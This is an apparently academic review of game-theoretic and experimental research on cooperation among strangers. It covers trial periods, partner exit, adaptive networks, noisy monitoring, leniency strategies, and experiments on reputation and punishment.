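Two newcomers would both gain by agreeing to skip the trial, but cheating would then become profitable for each of them. The shortest workable trial is therefore safe from such an agreement, while longer trials are less secure. Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara show that if newcomers can signal to each other before playing, only the most efficient of the stable trials survives. Without such signals, a population can keep a longer trial than it needs. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (Russell, Leung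 and Turrini, 2026) studies players who restart an agreed sequence of moves whenever their actions differ, and who copy strategies that earn more. These populations tend to settle on longer trials than necessary, because a longer trial can take hold from a wider range of starting points.

### Other ways to make starting again costly

Like a trial, difficulty in finding a new partner can make a current one worth keeping. Similarly, the fear of unemployment discourages shirking in the theory that Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1984. With b = 3, c = 1 and p = 7/8, people can cooperate from the first meeting if anyone without a partner fails to find one at least 38% of the time. Honest people also face this difficulty whenever they lose a partner by bad luck.

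Ghosh and Ray (1995), in *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows*, model a community in which some people care only about the present. New partners test each other and cooperate if the test goes well. The short-sighted people make cooperation possible, because the risk of meeting one discourages others from leaving a good partner. Ghosh and Ray also find that making patient people more patient has very different effects from increasing their number. The logic of their model suggests that this is because losing a partner hurts more when patient people care more about the future, while a replacement is easier to find when there are more of them.

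Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara get a similar effect without assuming that people differ in character. In one of their examples, each player gets 55 points from mutual cooperation, 60 from cheating a cooperator, −1 from being cheated and 0 from mutual defection. If everyone goes through a one-round trial, they average about 50 points a round. The population can also settle into a stable mixture, averaging about 54 points, in which nearly nine in ten of the people looking for a partner cooperate immediately and the rest defect in the first round. Because the early cooperators risk being cheated by a new partner, they hold on to a good one.

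Information can also replace part of the trial. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, partners who reached the cooperative stage can write each other letters. Having a letter shortens the trial, even though nobody can verify what it says.

### Whether exit helps on balance

These results show that free exit rules out full cooperation among strangers, but not that it lowers cooperation overall, since people who cannot leave often defect too. Graser and colleagues compared the two cases directly by simulating populations in which successful strategies spread and new ones appear at random. Averaged over benefit-to-cost ratios from 1 to 6 and a wide range of continuation probabilities, cooperation was 42% higher when players could leave. The exact figure depends on the parameter range, but the option to leave never lowered cooperation within it.

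Part of the reason is assortment, the tendency of cooperators to end up with other cooperators. After the trial, a player can respond to a defection by staying and defecting forever, so the cheat gains nothing for as long as the pair lasts, or by leaving, which frees the cheat to exploit someone else. Staying punishes cheats more when they are rare, but leaving works better when they are common, because the cooperators are settled in pairs and the pool of people looking for partners fills up with cheats, who mostly meet one another. Wherever cooperation eventually wins in the model, players who leave do better than players who stay and retaliate.

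Leaving also gives a population a way out of universal defection. Among people who always defect, someone who defects and then leaves does no worse than the rest. If defecting and leaving becomes common, players who stay after a round of mutual defection, and then cooperate if their partner also stayed, can spread.

Graser and colleagues assume that nobody makes mistakes and that everyone has exactly one partner. If people made mistakes, leaving after any defection would also separate honest partners, who would each have to start a new trial. The result is therefore strongest for relationships where it is easy to see what a partner did.

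### Links and strategies that change together

When people have several partners, changing partners alters the network around them. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak proposed a simple model of this in 2006, which Bara, Turrini and Andrighetto restate in *Enabling Imitation-Based Cooperation in Dynamic Social Networks* (2022). In the model, people form links at some rate, and links break at rates that depend on whether they join two cooperators, two defectors or one of each. If links change much faster than strategies, each kind of pair is linked for a stable share of the time.

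For example, suppose that in each short period an unlinked pair has an 18% chance of forming a link, a link between two cooperators has a 2% chance of breaking, and any other link has a 27% chance of breaking. Cooperator pairs are then linked 90% of the time (0.18/0.20), and other pairs 40% of the time (0.18/0.45).

Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. People earn these amounts only while they have a link, so their average payoffs are:

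| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 | 0 × 0.4 = 0 |
| **You defect** | 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 |

Defecting is still the better reply to a defector, but cooperating is now the better reply to a cooperator, so the dilemma has become a coordination game. If x is the share of cooperators, cooperators earn 2.7x and defectors earn 1.6x + 0.4(1 − x), so cooperators do better once they make up more than 27% of the population. Below that share they die out, no matter how fast links change.

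The payoffs here are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus one point for having a link at all. A cooperator therefore gets 3 points from a link with another cooperator, while a defector gets 4 from a link with a cooperator. Cooperators need to be linked to each other only a third more often than to defectors, since 3 × 4/3 = 4. The starting share they need depends on what a link between defectors is worth. Without the extra point, that link is worth nothing, so defectors lose nothing by being alone and cooperators need 40% of the population.

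The calculation assumes that links settle before anyone changes strategy. If strategies change much faster than links, the network is effectively fixed and the original dilemma returns. The key quantity is therefore the ratio of the two speeds.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, call this ratio W and vary it in simulations with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators at the start. Players sometimes copy a neighbour, and are more likely to copy one who earned more. At other times, a player linked to a defector may redirect that link to one of the defector's other neighbours. The number of links stays constant, and players know only about their neighbours.

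With 30 links per player and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, cooperators disappeared when W, the number of link updates per strategy update, was small, and eliminated defectors when W exceeded about 4. On a fixed network, where b/c must exceed the number of neighbours, cooperation would require a ratio above 30. The critical value of W rises with the number of links, because each player has more bad links to replace. It also rises when payoffs have a stronger influence on whom people copy, because defection then spreads faster.

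Cooperators can also protect themselves from defectors without converting them. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks* (Lee, Malik and Mucha, 2017) analyses a model in which cooperators replace defecting neighbours with people chosen at random from the rest of the population. The process stops when no cooperator is linked to a defector, which leaves the two in separate groups. If cooperators replace neighbours very quickly, the remaining defectors can therefore end up with nobody to learn cooperation from.

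### When less information helps

This problem of conversion explains why, in the simulations in *Cooperation in Evolving Social Networks* (Hanaki, Peterhansl and colleagues, 2007), cooperation was higher when players knew nothing about potential partners' past. That result seems to contradict everything said about reputation so far.

Players in this model copy the strategy of their highest-earning neighbour, unless their own earned more. Either player can end a link, but both must agree to form one. Each additional link costs a player more than the last. In simulations where links were fairly expensive and players met new partners at random, showing players a potential partner's last action lowered the share of cooperators by about nine percentage points.

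To see why, suppose a defector with no other links meets a cooperator who already has three cooperating partners. With payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.4 for cheating a cooperator and nothing for being cheated, the cooperator earns 3 from four links and the defector earns 1.4 from one. One of the link costs that Hanaki and colleagues use is 0.05 times the square of the number of links, which leaves the cooperator with 2.2 and the defector with 1.35. The defector sees that the cooperator earned more and switches to cooperation. If the cooperator had known about the defector's past, the link would not have formed.

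Information protects cooperators, but it can also stop cooperation from spreading. Introductions through mutual friends had a similar drawback. If a defector was linked to a cooperator and the cooperator's three friends, it would get the highest payoff by cheating them all, and the others would copy it. Players did better when they were cautious about strangers and judged them only by earlier experiences with strangers. This caution meant fewer links, so one defector could do less damage.

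The result depends heavily on how players learn. A defector who worked out the best reply, instead of copying the highest earner, would keep defecting on the cooperator until the link broke. Hanaki and colleagues also found that cooperation rose by about two percentage points for each increase of ten in the ratio of partner updates to strategy updates.

### When very fast change hurts

In all these network models, players choose whom to leave. When relationships instead end for reasons outside the players' control, faster change only shortens them, as a higher s does in the derivation above.

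*Evolution of cooperation on temporal networks* simulates the game on records of who met whom at a scientific conference, in a French high school and in an office. Players could not choose their contacts, which were set by the records. Cooperation was usually higher than on a fixed network made from the same contacts, except when the network changed about as fast as strategies did, because clusters of cooperators then had no time to form.

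Some researchers have proposed that faster partner change always helps cooperation above a threshold speed, and others that an intermediate speed is best, as some laboratory experiments have found. Bara and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions about how people form links and whom they copy. Their framework can produce a threshold or, under other assumptions, a middle range of speeds that favours defection. They suspect that many such patterns come from stopping after a limited number of rounds, which would make short experiments a poor guide to where a population ends up.

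### Reacting quickly to weak evidence

Speed also determines how much evidence people have when they react. In 1991 Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce published an analysis of partners who see only a noisy signal of whether both are making an effort. Like the firms in Green and Porter's cartel, the partners cannot tell who is at fault, so any punishment hurts them both.

Suppose partners are punished with probability x when both work and with a higher probability y when one slacks. To deter slacking, the loss from punishment must be at least the gain from slacking divided by y − x. Partners who both work are still punished with probability x, so their expected loss is at least x/(y − x) times that gain.

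Suppose two people run a small business that averages one sale a week if both work and one every four weeks if either slacks. If they punish each other after every week without a sale, they do so in 37% of weeks when both work and 78% when one slacks. For every point a week that slacking would save, they lose about 0.9 points a week to mistaken punishments. If they instead punish each other after every day without a sale, they do so on 87% of days when both work and 96% when one slacks. Because a day without a sale is such weak evidence of slacking, the loss rises to nearly 9 points a week, and cooperation is probably no longer worthwhile.

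Abreu and colleagues showed that partners can do better if they learn about sales late and in batches. If they instead see sales every day and only wait until Friday to react, a sale on Monday makes the week safe, and both can slack until Friday.

The result differs when the evidence is bad news. Suppose customers complain on average once every four weeks if both partners work and once a week if one slacks. Reacting to any week with a complaint wastes about 0.5 points a week, and reacting to any day with one wastes 0.4. A complaint is strong evidence whenever it arrives, whereas a day without a sale is not. Quick reactions therefore do the most harm when people have to infer misconduct from a lack of good results.

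### Turnover that keeps reputations alive

A change in the person behind a reputation can also help. Cripps and colleagues found that a selfish shop owner's good reputation cannot last if customers see noisy signs of effort and the owner never changes. In their 2012 article *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations*, Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson studied owners who change without customers noticing.

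Suppose a shop has a 1% chance of changing hands before each customer arrives, and one new owner in ten always makes an effort. However bad the shop's record, a customer must allow at least a 0.1% chance that it now has such an owner. If each sign of effort is right 85% of the time, a good sign multiplies the odds by 5.7, and four good signs in a row bring the probability above 50%. Without turnover, a long bad record could push the probability so low that hundreds of good signs would not raise it much, and a selfish owner would have no reason to try.

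Turnover also stops customers from becoming too sure that a good shop is honest. Even after a perfect record, there is nearly a 1% chance that a dishonest owner has just taken over. Two bad signs in a row raise that chance to about a quarter, so a lapse still hurts the shop's reputation.

Ekmekci and colleagues prove that if changes of ownership are rare enough, a patient owner is guaranteed a high average payoff after any history, not only at the start. Under general conditions, and with enough possible kinds of owner, this payoff approaches the most the owner could get by committing to a way of behaving. The benefit disappears if ownership changes too often. If shops changed hands after every other customer, for example, customers could learn little about the current owner from a shop's record.

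### How noise and the pace of change interact

Economists usually conclude that patient people should deal with many partners, for instance because this lets them specialise, and that impatient people should keep to fixed partnerships. Fudenberg and Wolitzky's *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* shows that patience alone does not make dealing with many partners the better choice when records are noisy, because errors do more harm in a community than in a pair.

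Networks with an updating rate allow a more exact comparison. If 9% of pairs can revise their link each round, a player who decides to leave a particular neighbour waits about 11 rounds on average (1/0.09). At 50%, the average wait is two rounds. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, each player chooses one action for all neighbours, 15% of actions are reversed, and records show the last five actions.

| | 9% of pairs can revise | 50% of pairs can revise |
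|---|---|---|
| Mean wait for a chance to cut a link | 11 rounds | 2 rounds |
| Cost of cooperating with a constant defector during the wait | 11 points | 2 points |
| Expected cost if the neighbour has a 39% chance of being a defector | 4.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Chance that a given neighbour can react while a defection is still on record | 38% | 97% |
| Average life of an honest pair's link if either player cuts it after seeing a defection in the latest round | 40 rounds | 7 rounds |

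When one person in ten is a defector, someone who has cooperated in two of five recorded acts has a 39% chance of being one. Anyone who cooperates with such a neighbour risks losing c in every round until the next chance to leave. The expected loss is the probability of a defector times c times the wait, so it is more than five times as high at the slower rate. If the game ends after eight rounds on average, it often ends before the next chance to leave, and the expected loss is a little under three times as high.

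Slow linking also increases the loss from being too harsh. Cutting off an honest neighbour loses b − c in each round until the pair can link again, in total about 22 points at 9% and 4 points at 50%. If the only alternative to a link is no link, a player who must decide once should keep any neighbour whose chance of being a defector is below two thirds. This threshold doesn't depend on the wait, because a longer wait increases the losses from keeping a defector and from cutting off an honest neighbour by the same proportion.

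Frequent chances to revise let a player learn more about a doubtful neighbour before deciding whether to leave. With a 50% chance to revise each round, the player can keep the neighbour, watch for two more rounds and then leave. If the neighbour defects in both rounds, the probability that they are a defector rises from 39% to 95%, and the player has lost about two points finding out. With a 9% chance, the player learns just as quickly but then keeps losing points for another 11 rounds on average, instead of two, before being able to leave.

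Players also need to be more lenient when links update quickly. If either of two honest players cuts the link at the next opportunity after an accidental defection, half of these accidents end the relationship at an updating rate of 50%, compared with one in eleven at 9%. If players instead cut links only with partners who show at most one cooperative act in five, an honest link would last several hundred rounds at the faster rate. They would miss about one in six constant defectors at each check, but could check again two rounds later.

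## Experiments on pairs whose actions are sometimes reversed by chance

Dreber and colleagues studied how people balance leniency against deterrence in laboratory sessions at Harvard in 2009 and 2010. Their 384 participants played repeated donation games on computers, with a new partner for each game. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main sessions the computer reversed each action with probability 1/8. Participants knew both probabilities, and they learned when the computer had reversed their own action but not when it had reversed their partner's.

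Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, so b/c was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. At the highest ratio, the researchers also ran sessions with an error rate of 1/16 and sessions with no errors. Each participant took part in only one kind of session. Nobody met the same person twice, or met anyone who had played with an earlier partner, so a player's conduct could not affect later games.

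The results below come from the last four games of each session, when participants had gained some experience. The leniency column gives the share of players who kept cooperating after their partner's first defection, if both had cooperated until then. The forgiveness column gives the share who returned to cooperation after punishing a partner.

| b/c | Error rate | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
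|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 87% | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 83% | 78% | 42% | 19% |

At b/c = 1.5, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the three higher ratios, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61%. Leniency also rose sharply between 1.5 and 2. (The article gives leniency at 1.5 as 29% in one place and 17% in another, but both figures are far below the 63% at a ratio of 2.)

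Raising b/c above 2 had less effect on cooperation. In games without errors, cooperation is high mainly where it is the better choice even if the partner is as likely to always defect as to play tit-for-tat. With an error rate of 1/8, this test predicts a jump in cooperation between b/c = 2 and 2.5, but the largest rise came between 1.5 and 2. The test is therefore a poorer guide when chance can reverse actions.

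### Working out strategies from choices

These figures describe how people reacted to particular events. To find out what rules people followed, Dreber and colleagues listed 20 strategies, taken partly from theory and partly from what participants wrote about their own play. They assumed that each person used one strategy throughout the last four games but sometimes departed from it. They then looked for the mix of strategies in the population that made the observed choices most likely.

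Suppose a partner defects in rounds 3, 6 and 7 of an eight-round game, and the participant cooperates every time except in round 8. Tit-for-tat would have defected in rounds 4, 7 and 8, and tit-for-two-tats only in round 8. If people depart from their strategy in 10% of choices, each choice that fits one strategy but not the other favours the first by 9 to 1. Cooperating in rounds 4 and 7 therefore makes tit-for-two-tats 81 times as likely as tit-for-tat to have produced this play. The defection in round 8 makes it 9 times as likely as unconditional cooperation. In the sessions with errors, people departed from their strategy in an estimated 9% to 12% of choices.

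Errors make it easier to infer people's strategies from their actions. If two people cooperate in every round, an observer never learns how either would have responded to a defection, so tit-for-tat looks the same as permanent retaliation or unconditional cooperation.

The next table groups the estimated shares. "Lenient tit-for-tat" covers strategies that punish only after two or three defections in a row and then return to cooperation. "Lenient permanent retaliation" covers strategies that stop cooperating for good, but only after someone has defected in two or three rounds in a row.

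| Strategy | b/c = 1.5, error 1/8 | b/c = 2, error 1/8 | b/c = 2.5, error 1/8 | b/c = 4, error 1/8 | b/c = 4, error 1/16 | b/c = 4, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 29% | 17% | 14% | 23% | 5% | 7% |
| Tit-for-tat | 19% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Permanent retaliation | 14% | 7% | 11% | 4% | 3% | 15% |
| Lenient tit-for-tat | 6% | 14% | 33% | 41% | 74% | 0% |
| Lenient permanent retaliation | 12% | 46% | 26% | 16% | 9% | 16% |
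| Always cooperate | 0% | 3% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 24% |
| Other | 20% | 7% | 7% | 3% | 5% | 24% |

Lenient tit-for-tat did not appear without errors, but accounted for three quarters of players at an error rate of 1/16. In a questionnaire, many participants said they had attributed a first defection to chance. The share of players using win-stay, lose-shift, which is an equilibrium at b/c = 4, was not distinguishable from zero in any of these sessions. Dreber and colleagues had expected people to find it odd to resume cooperating just after both players had defected, as this strategy does. They could test only one form of opportunistic play, cooperating once and then always defecting, and no more than 2% of players appeared to use it in any kind of session.

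The method can only detect strategies on the list, and trials on simulated data suggested that it may miss any used by fewer than 5% of players. Eight-round games are also too short to distinguish permanent punishment from long but temporary punishment. The broad difference between games with and without errors is much more certain than the estimated share of any one strategy.

### What leniency earned

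Dreber and colleagues estimated how much each strategy would earn against the mixture of strategies people actually used. At b/c = 1.5, always defecting earned the most. At a ratio of 2, it earned about 6% less than the best strategy in use, at 2.5 about 23% less, and at 4 about 29% less. Lenient strategies earned the most at all three higher ratios.

Lenient strategies could be exploited. A player who defected in the first round and then played tit-for-two-tats would have earned more than any cooperative strategy at b/c = 2.5 and 4, but by less than 1%. At b/c = 2, the best strategy that opened with a defection would have beaten the best cooperative one by about 5%. Almost nobody played this way. Leniency's success also depended on the other strategies in play, since if everyone played tit-for-two-tats, a player could gain by defecting every second round.

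Errors can even make a lenient strategy stable. Suppose both players retaliate permanently after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Without errors, a player can defect once without being punished and then cooperate, but errors make that defection risky because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. At b/c = 4, the strategy is an equilibrium if the error rate is between about 3% and 28%, but not if it is zero.

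It is harder to explain why some participants kept defecting. At b/c = 4 with an error rate of 1/8, 16% of participants defected in more than 85% of their rounds, although cooperating would have earned them more. Dreber and colleagues suggest that these people never learned how much they could gain by cooperating. Someone who expects everyone to defect has no reason to try cooperating, and random errors make it harder to notice that a partner is defecting in response to one's own defections. Meeting a partner who cooperated in the first round did not make these participants more likely to cooperate in the next game.

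Kindness does not seem to account for leniency. After the repeated games, participants could share money with a stranger who had no way to repay them. Those who gave more were no more likely to keep cooperating after a partner's first defection. This fits the payoffs, since leniency was usually the profitable choice.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading economics journals, using samples large enough to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the original effect. One was an earlier experiment by Dreber and colleagues, for which they compared benefit-to-cost ratios (b/c) of 1.5 and 2 and again found significantly more cooperation at the higher ratio. Eleven of the 18 replications found a significant effect in the original direction, and effects across all 18 averaged 66% of the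 original size. Anna Dreber co-wrote both studies, but the replication teams published their analysis plans before collecting data. They did not retest the effect of the error rate or the measures of leniency, for which the best independent evidence comes from experiments with other kinds of noise.

### Why one error in sixteen did little harm

At b/c = 4, an error rate of 1/16 left cooperation at 82%, statistically indistinguishable from the 78% without errors. An error rate of 1/8 lowered it to 59%. Part of the explanation lies in how leniency copes with accidents. Take an eight-round game between two people who always mean to cooperate:

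| | Error rate 1/16 | Error rate 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of accidental defections | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one accident | 64% | 88% |
| Chance that one player accidentally defects twice in a row | 5% | 18% |

Two tit-for-tat players would start retaliating in most games at either error rate, as in the spiral that the theory predicts. Two tit-for-two-tats players would start only after the same person had two accidents in a row, which happens in one game in 20 at the lower rate but nearly one in five at the higher rate. Doubling the error rate more than triples the risk because retaliation requires two consecutive errors.

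The other part of the explanation is that more people defected from the start. The estimated share who always defected was 5% at an error rate of 1/16 and 23% at 1/8. This also made leniency riskier at the higher rate. Under the rule that one cooperation cancels one defection, a partner who has done each once is as suspect as a newcomer, so the chance that such a partner always defects is small at the lower rate and substantial at the higher one. Players were a little more lenient at the lower rate, although Dreber and colleagues found this surprising and the difference in leniency after a first defection could be due to chance.

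The experiment varied the error rate only at b/c = 4, where cooperation is most profitable. An error rate of 1/16 might reduce cooperation more when people gain less from cooperating and so have less reason to forgive a defection.

### Signals that do not show who defected

In the Harvard experiment, chance sometimes changed a player's action, but everyone could see which player had apparently defected. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, studied a harder case, modelled on Green and Porter's cartel. After each round of a prisoner's dilemma, the two players saw a single number that tended to be higher the more they had cooperated. Chance also affected the number, and a low one did not show who was at fault. Each game lasted ten rounds on average.

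The researchers tested five levels of noise, from a perfectly accurate signal to one that carried no information, and added a game played only once. By their calculations, cooperation could be an equilibrium at the three lowest levels but not at the two highest. Cooperation fell steadily as noise rose. It was below the theoretical maximum when noise was low and above it when noise was high. People cooperated less with an uninformative signal than in the one-shot game, and when noise was high but finite they cooperated no more than in the one-shot game. As people gained experience over the session, cooperation grew when the signal was good and shrank when it was poor.

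Most players seemed to cooperate if the latest number was above a threshold and defect otherwise. With noisier signals, they tolerated lower numbers before punishing and returned to cooperation at lower numbers. People became more lenient here too, but not by enough to keep cooperation from falling. This is probably because players cannot target their punishment when the signal does not reveal who defected, whereas two players who see separate signals can respond to each other's conduct.

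### When each player sees something different

Noise can also leave two players with different information about what happened in their game. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of monitoring among 206 participants at New York University, with a continuation probability of 0.9 and a b/c of 3.8. With perfect monitoring, each player saw what the other had done. With public monitoring, each player's action produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. With private monitoring, each player saw only the signal about the other. The average payoffs were the same under all three kinds of monitoring.

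Private monitoring should make cooperation very difficult. Suppose Ann is certain that Ben is cooperating and sees a signal that he defected. She should conclude that the signal was wrong and ignore it, because if she retaliates, Ben will probably see an unexplained defection and retaliate in turn. But if she always ignores bad signals, Ben can safely defect. So no equilibrium can have both players cooperate with certainty and punish every bad signal. In theory, cooperation requires each player to be unsure what the other will do, with the probabilities carefully balanced.

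People managed anyway. In the last four games of each session, the results were as follows:

| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring | Private monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

The next table shows how players responded to the previous round.

| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring | Private monitoring |
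|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after cooperating and seeing a defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperated after defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| Estimated share using lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Overall cooperation was significantly higher with public noise than with no noise. Cooperation with private signals did not differ significantly from either. Dreber and colleagues also found higher cooperation at their low error rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, while Aoyagi and Fréchette found lower cooperation even with small amounts of noise. Moderate noise does not necessarily reduce cooperation when players can see whose action looked bad, but the evidence that it raises cooperation is mixed.

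Under private monitoring, an estimated 20% of players used a strategy that keeps a running count of signals. The count starts at zero, rises by one after each good signal and falls by one after each bad one, but stays between −2 and 2. The player cooperates whenever the count is zero or more. After two good signals, the player keeps cooperating through two bad ones and defects after a third, but a bad signal in the first round leads to defection in the second. Nobody appeared to use this strategy under perfect monitoring. The count resembles inference from a record of past actions in which each cooperation cancels one defection, except that its limits reduce the influence of older signals.

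Comparing how strongly players respond to signals with and without noise tests the theory of leniency directly. For players who look only at the last round, the rates of retaliation after a bad and a good signal must differ by at least c/(δ(1 − 2ε)b) to deter defection, which is 29% here without noise and 37% with it. If players balanced their responses at this minimum, they would react more strongly when signals were noisy. Instead, the measured difference was 35% with perfect monitoring, 25% with public signals and 30% with private ones. The order of the three figures was different in round 2 alone, though, and players who use longer histories do not have to satisfy the formula in every round, because they can still deter defection by letting one bad signal pass and punishing the second.

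The version Aoyagi and colleagues published in 2019 reaches the same broad conclusion, that noise makes strategies more lenient and more complex. This change offsets part of the loss that noise would otherwise cause.

### Revealing or stating intentions

Reversed actions make cooperation harder largely because players can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. In a 2015 experiment, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Anna Dreber had the computer reverse some actions but showed each player what the other had intended. Cooperation was higher than when intentions were hidden, and about as high as in games without errors. Most players responded only to intentions and used simpler strategies that depended on fewer past rounds, since they no longer needed several rounds to judge what a partner meant.

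Some players still responded to outcomes. When cooperation was very profitable, some did not punish an intended defection if chance had turned it into cooperation. When it was less profitable, some punished accidental defections even though they knew the partner had meant to cooperate.

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to take someone's word for what they intended. In 2017 Antonio Arechar, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand let players send a message saying which action they had chosen. The messages cost nothing and could be false, but most participants told the truth. Messages raised cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and lowered it when those returns were low. Claiming good intentions therefore helps when people already have a selfish reason to cooperate, because they would lose by wasting their credibility, but it does little to make up for the lack of such a reason.

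Talking before a game helps people start out cooperating but may not keep cooperation going. In 2024, Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler reported that when players could chat before a noisy game, cooperation was high in the first round but then declined steadily and substantially.

Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, kept the chat and tried to make the signals more useful. Their 144 participants at the University of Konstanz played seven repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.8 and b/c = 2.25. Each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In half of the sessions, errors were independent across the two players. In the other half, two players who chose the same action always received the same signal, so different signals meant that they had chosen different actions.

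With correlated signals, a player who had cooperated could be sure that the other had defected if their signals differed. A pair could therefore agree to cooperate until the signals differed and then defect permanently. Two players who both cooperated would never trigger this punishment, while a single defection would trigger it 68% of the time. This strategy can support full cooperation at any continuation probability above 0.54. With independent signals, permanent retaliation would need a probability of 0.81, just above the experiment's 0.8, and the researchers calculate that no strategy based on the public signals could support cooperation in equilibrium.

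More than half of the participants with linked signals understood how to use them and did so, but participants with linked signals did not cooperate more than those with independent signals. Most of those who used the linked signals retaliated permanently at the first mismatch, so one deliberate defection ended cooperation for the rest of the game. With independent signals, nobody could be certain of a defection, and players were more lenient. Linked signals made punishment more accurate but also harsher, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

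### Paying to punish in groups

In experiments on groups that share the benefits of everyone's contributions, members can often pay to reduce a particular person's earnings, so they need not punish the innocent. In the usual version, a player gives up 1 point to remove 3 from someone else, which destroys 4 points in all. When everyone can see who contributed, the threat of punishment can raise contributions enough to cover its cost.

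Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner tested this in 2012 with groups of three who played together for 50 rounds. In some groups, the public record had a 10% chance of showing a contribution as a failure to contribute. Even if all three members contributed, there was a 27% chance in each round that at least one appeared not to have. With accurate records, stronger punishments raised average earnings after subtracting the cost of fines. With faulty records, the usual punishment option left groups worse off than having none, even in later rounds. A harsher option brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because the extra contributions made up for the points destroyed.

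Camerer and colleagues also included this experiment in their replication project and again found that the punishment option lowers net earnings when monitoring is faulty.

Noise thus harms costly fines more than it harms leniency between two people. A lenient partner who overlooks a doubtful defection loses one benefit. A group member who fines a contributor by mistake destroys points at once and may provoke a grievance.

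In all of these experiments the computer assigned partners or group members, and nobody could leave before the end of the game. Players in a pair could respond to a defector only by defecting, so their leniency may show trust in the partner or only the lack of a better option. In the Harvard sessions with b/c = 4 and an error rate of 1/8, two players who both meant to cooperate earned 5.25 points a round on average, compared with 0.75 for two who both meant to defect. Anyone paired with a constant defector had to stay in that pair until chance ended the game.

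## Experiments on missing, costly and falsified reputations

Even without chance errors, people can be unsure of a partner's past because records are missing, costly to check or false. Experimenters have studied each problem separately.

### What strangers need to know

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, tested how much people need to know about strangers before they will help them. Their 192 participants at Penn State University played 14 rounds and never met the same person twice, so nobody could repay a partner directly. In each round, one member of each pair, the mover, could keep an amount of money or give it up so that the other received $1.25. This amount was $0.25 in half of the sessions, for a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 5, and $0.75 in the other half, for a ratio of about 1.7.

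Some movers knew nothing about the other person. Others saw whether that person had given or kept in their last turn as mover. A third group also saw what that person's partner had done before, so they could tell whether someone had refused a cheat or a giver. The "leading eight" rules depend on this distinction.

With no information, movers gave 75% of the time when giving was cheap and 19% when it was expensive. Under Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b, movers have no selfish reason to give when nobody will hear of it, so much of this giving must have had other motives. Movers were probably influenced in part by their own experience. Across all sessions, they gave 71% of the time if they had received a gift the last time they could, and 33% if they had not.

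When giving was expensive, each additional piece of information increased giving. When it was cheap, seeing only the last action did not clearly increase giving. The sessions with the fuller record again had the most giving, but the difference could be due to chance. The table shows how often movers gave, depending on what they saw.

| What the mover saw about the other person | Giving is cheap | Giving is expensive |
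|---|---|---|
| Last action only: gave | 69% | 43% |
| Last action only: kept | 58% | 30% |
| Fuller record: gave to a giver | 91% | 66% |
| Fuller record: gave to someone who had kept | 80% | 49% |
| Fuller record: refused someone who had kept | 75% | 32% |
| Fuller record: refused a giver | 50% | 29% |

The fuller record mainly increased the reward for giving to givers. Movers were only slightly more willing to excuse a justified refusal, and hardly more willing when giving was expensive (32% against 29%). So people used the extra information, but not quite as the leading eight require.

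Across all sessions, each additional gift cost a participant 50 cents on average but lowered their total earnings by only about 9 cents, because participants recovered most of the cost through a good reputation. Each condition had only two sessions, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### How long a record must be

Bolton and colleagues assigned participants their partners. When people choose their own partners, a record also helps them decide whom to deal with. Cuesta and colleagues (2015) let participants choose and varied the length of the record. Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini (2016) summarise this experiment in *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*.

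In Madrid, 243 participants played in groups of 17 to 25, and each chose one action for all their neighbours. Cooperators earned 7 points from each cooperating neighbour and defectors earned 10, while neither earned anything from a defecting neighbour. After each round, players could cut any of their links and propose up to five new ones. Depending on the session, they saw either nobody's past actions or the last one, three or five actions of everyone in the group.

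Cooperation fell from about 50% to 20% over 25 rounds when players saw no record of past actions. It held at about 50% when they saw one past action and about 60% when they saw three or five, with no measurable difference between three and five.

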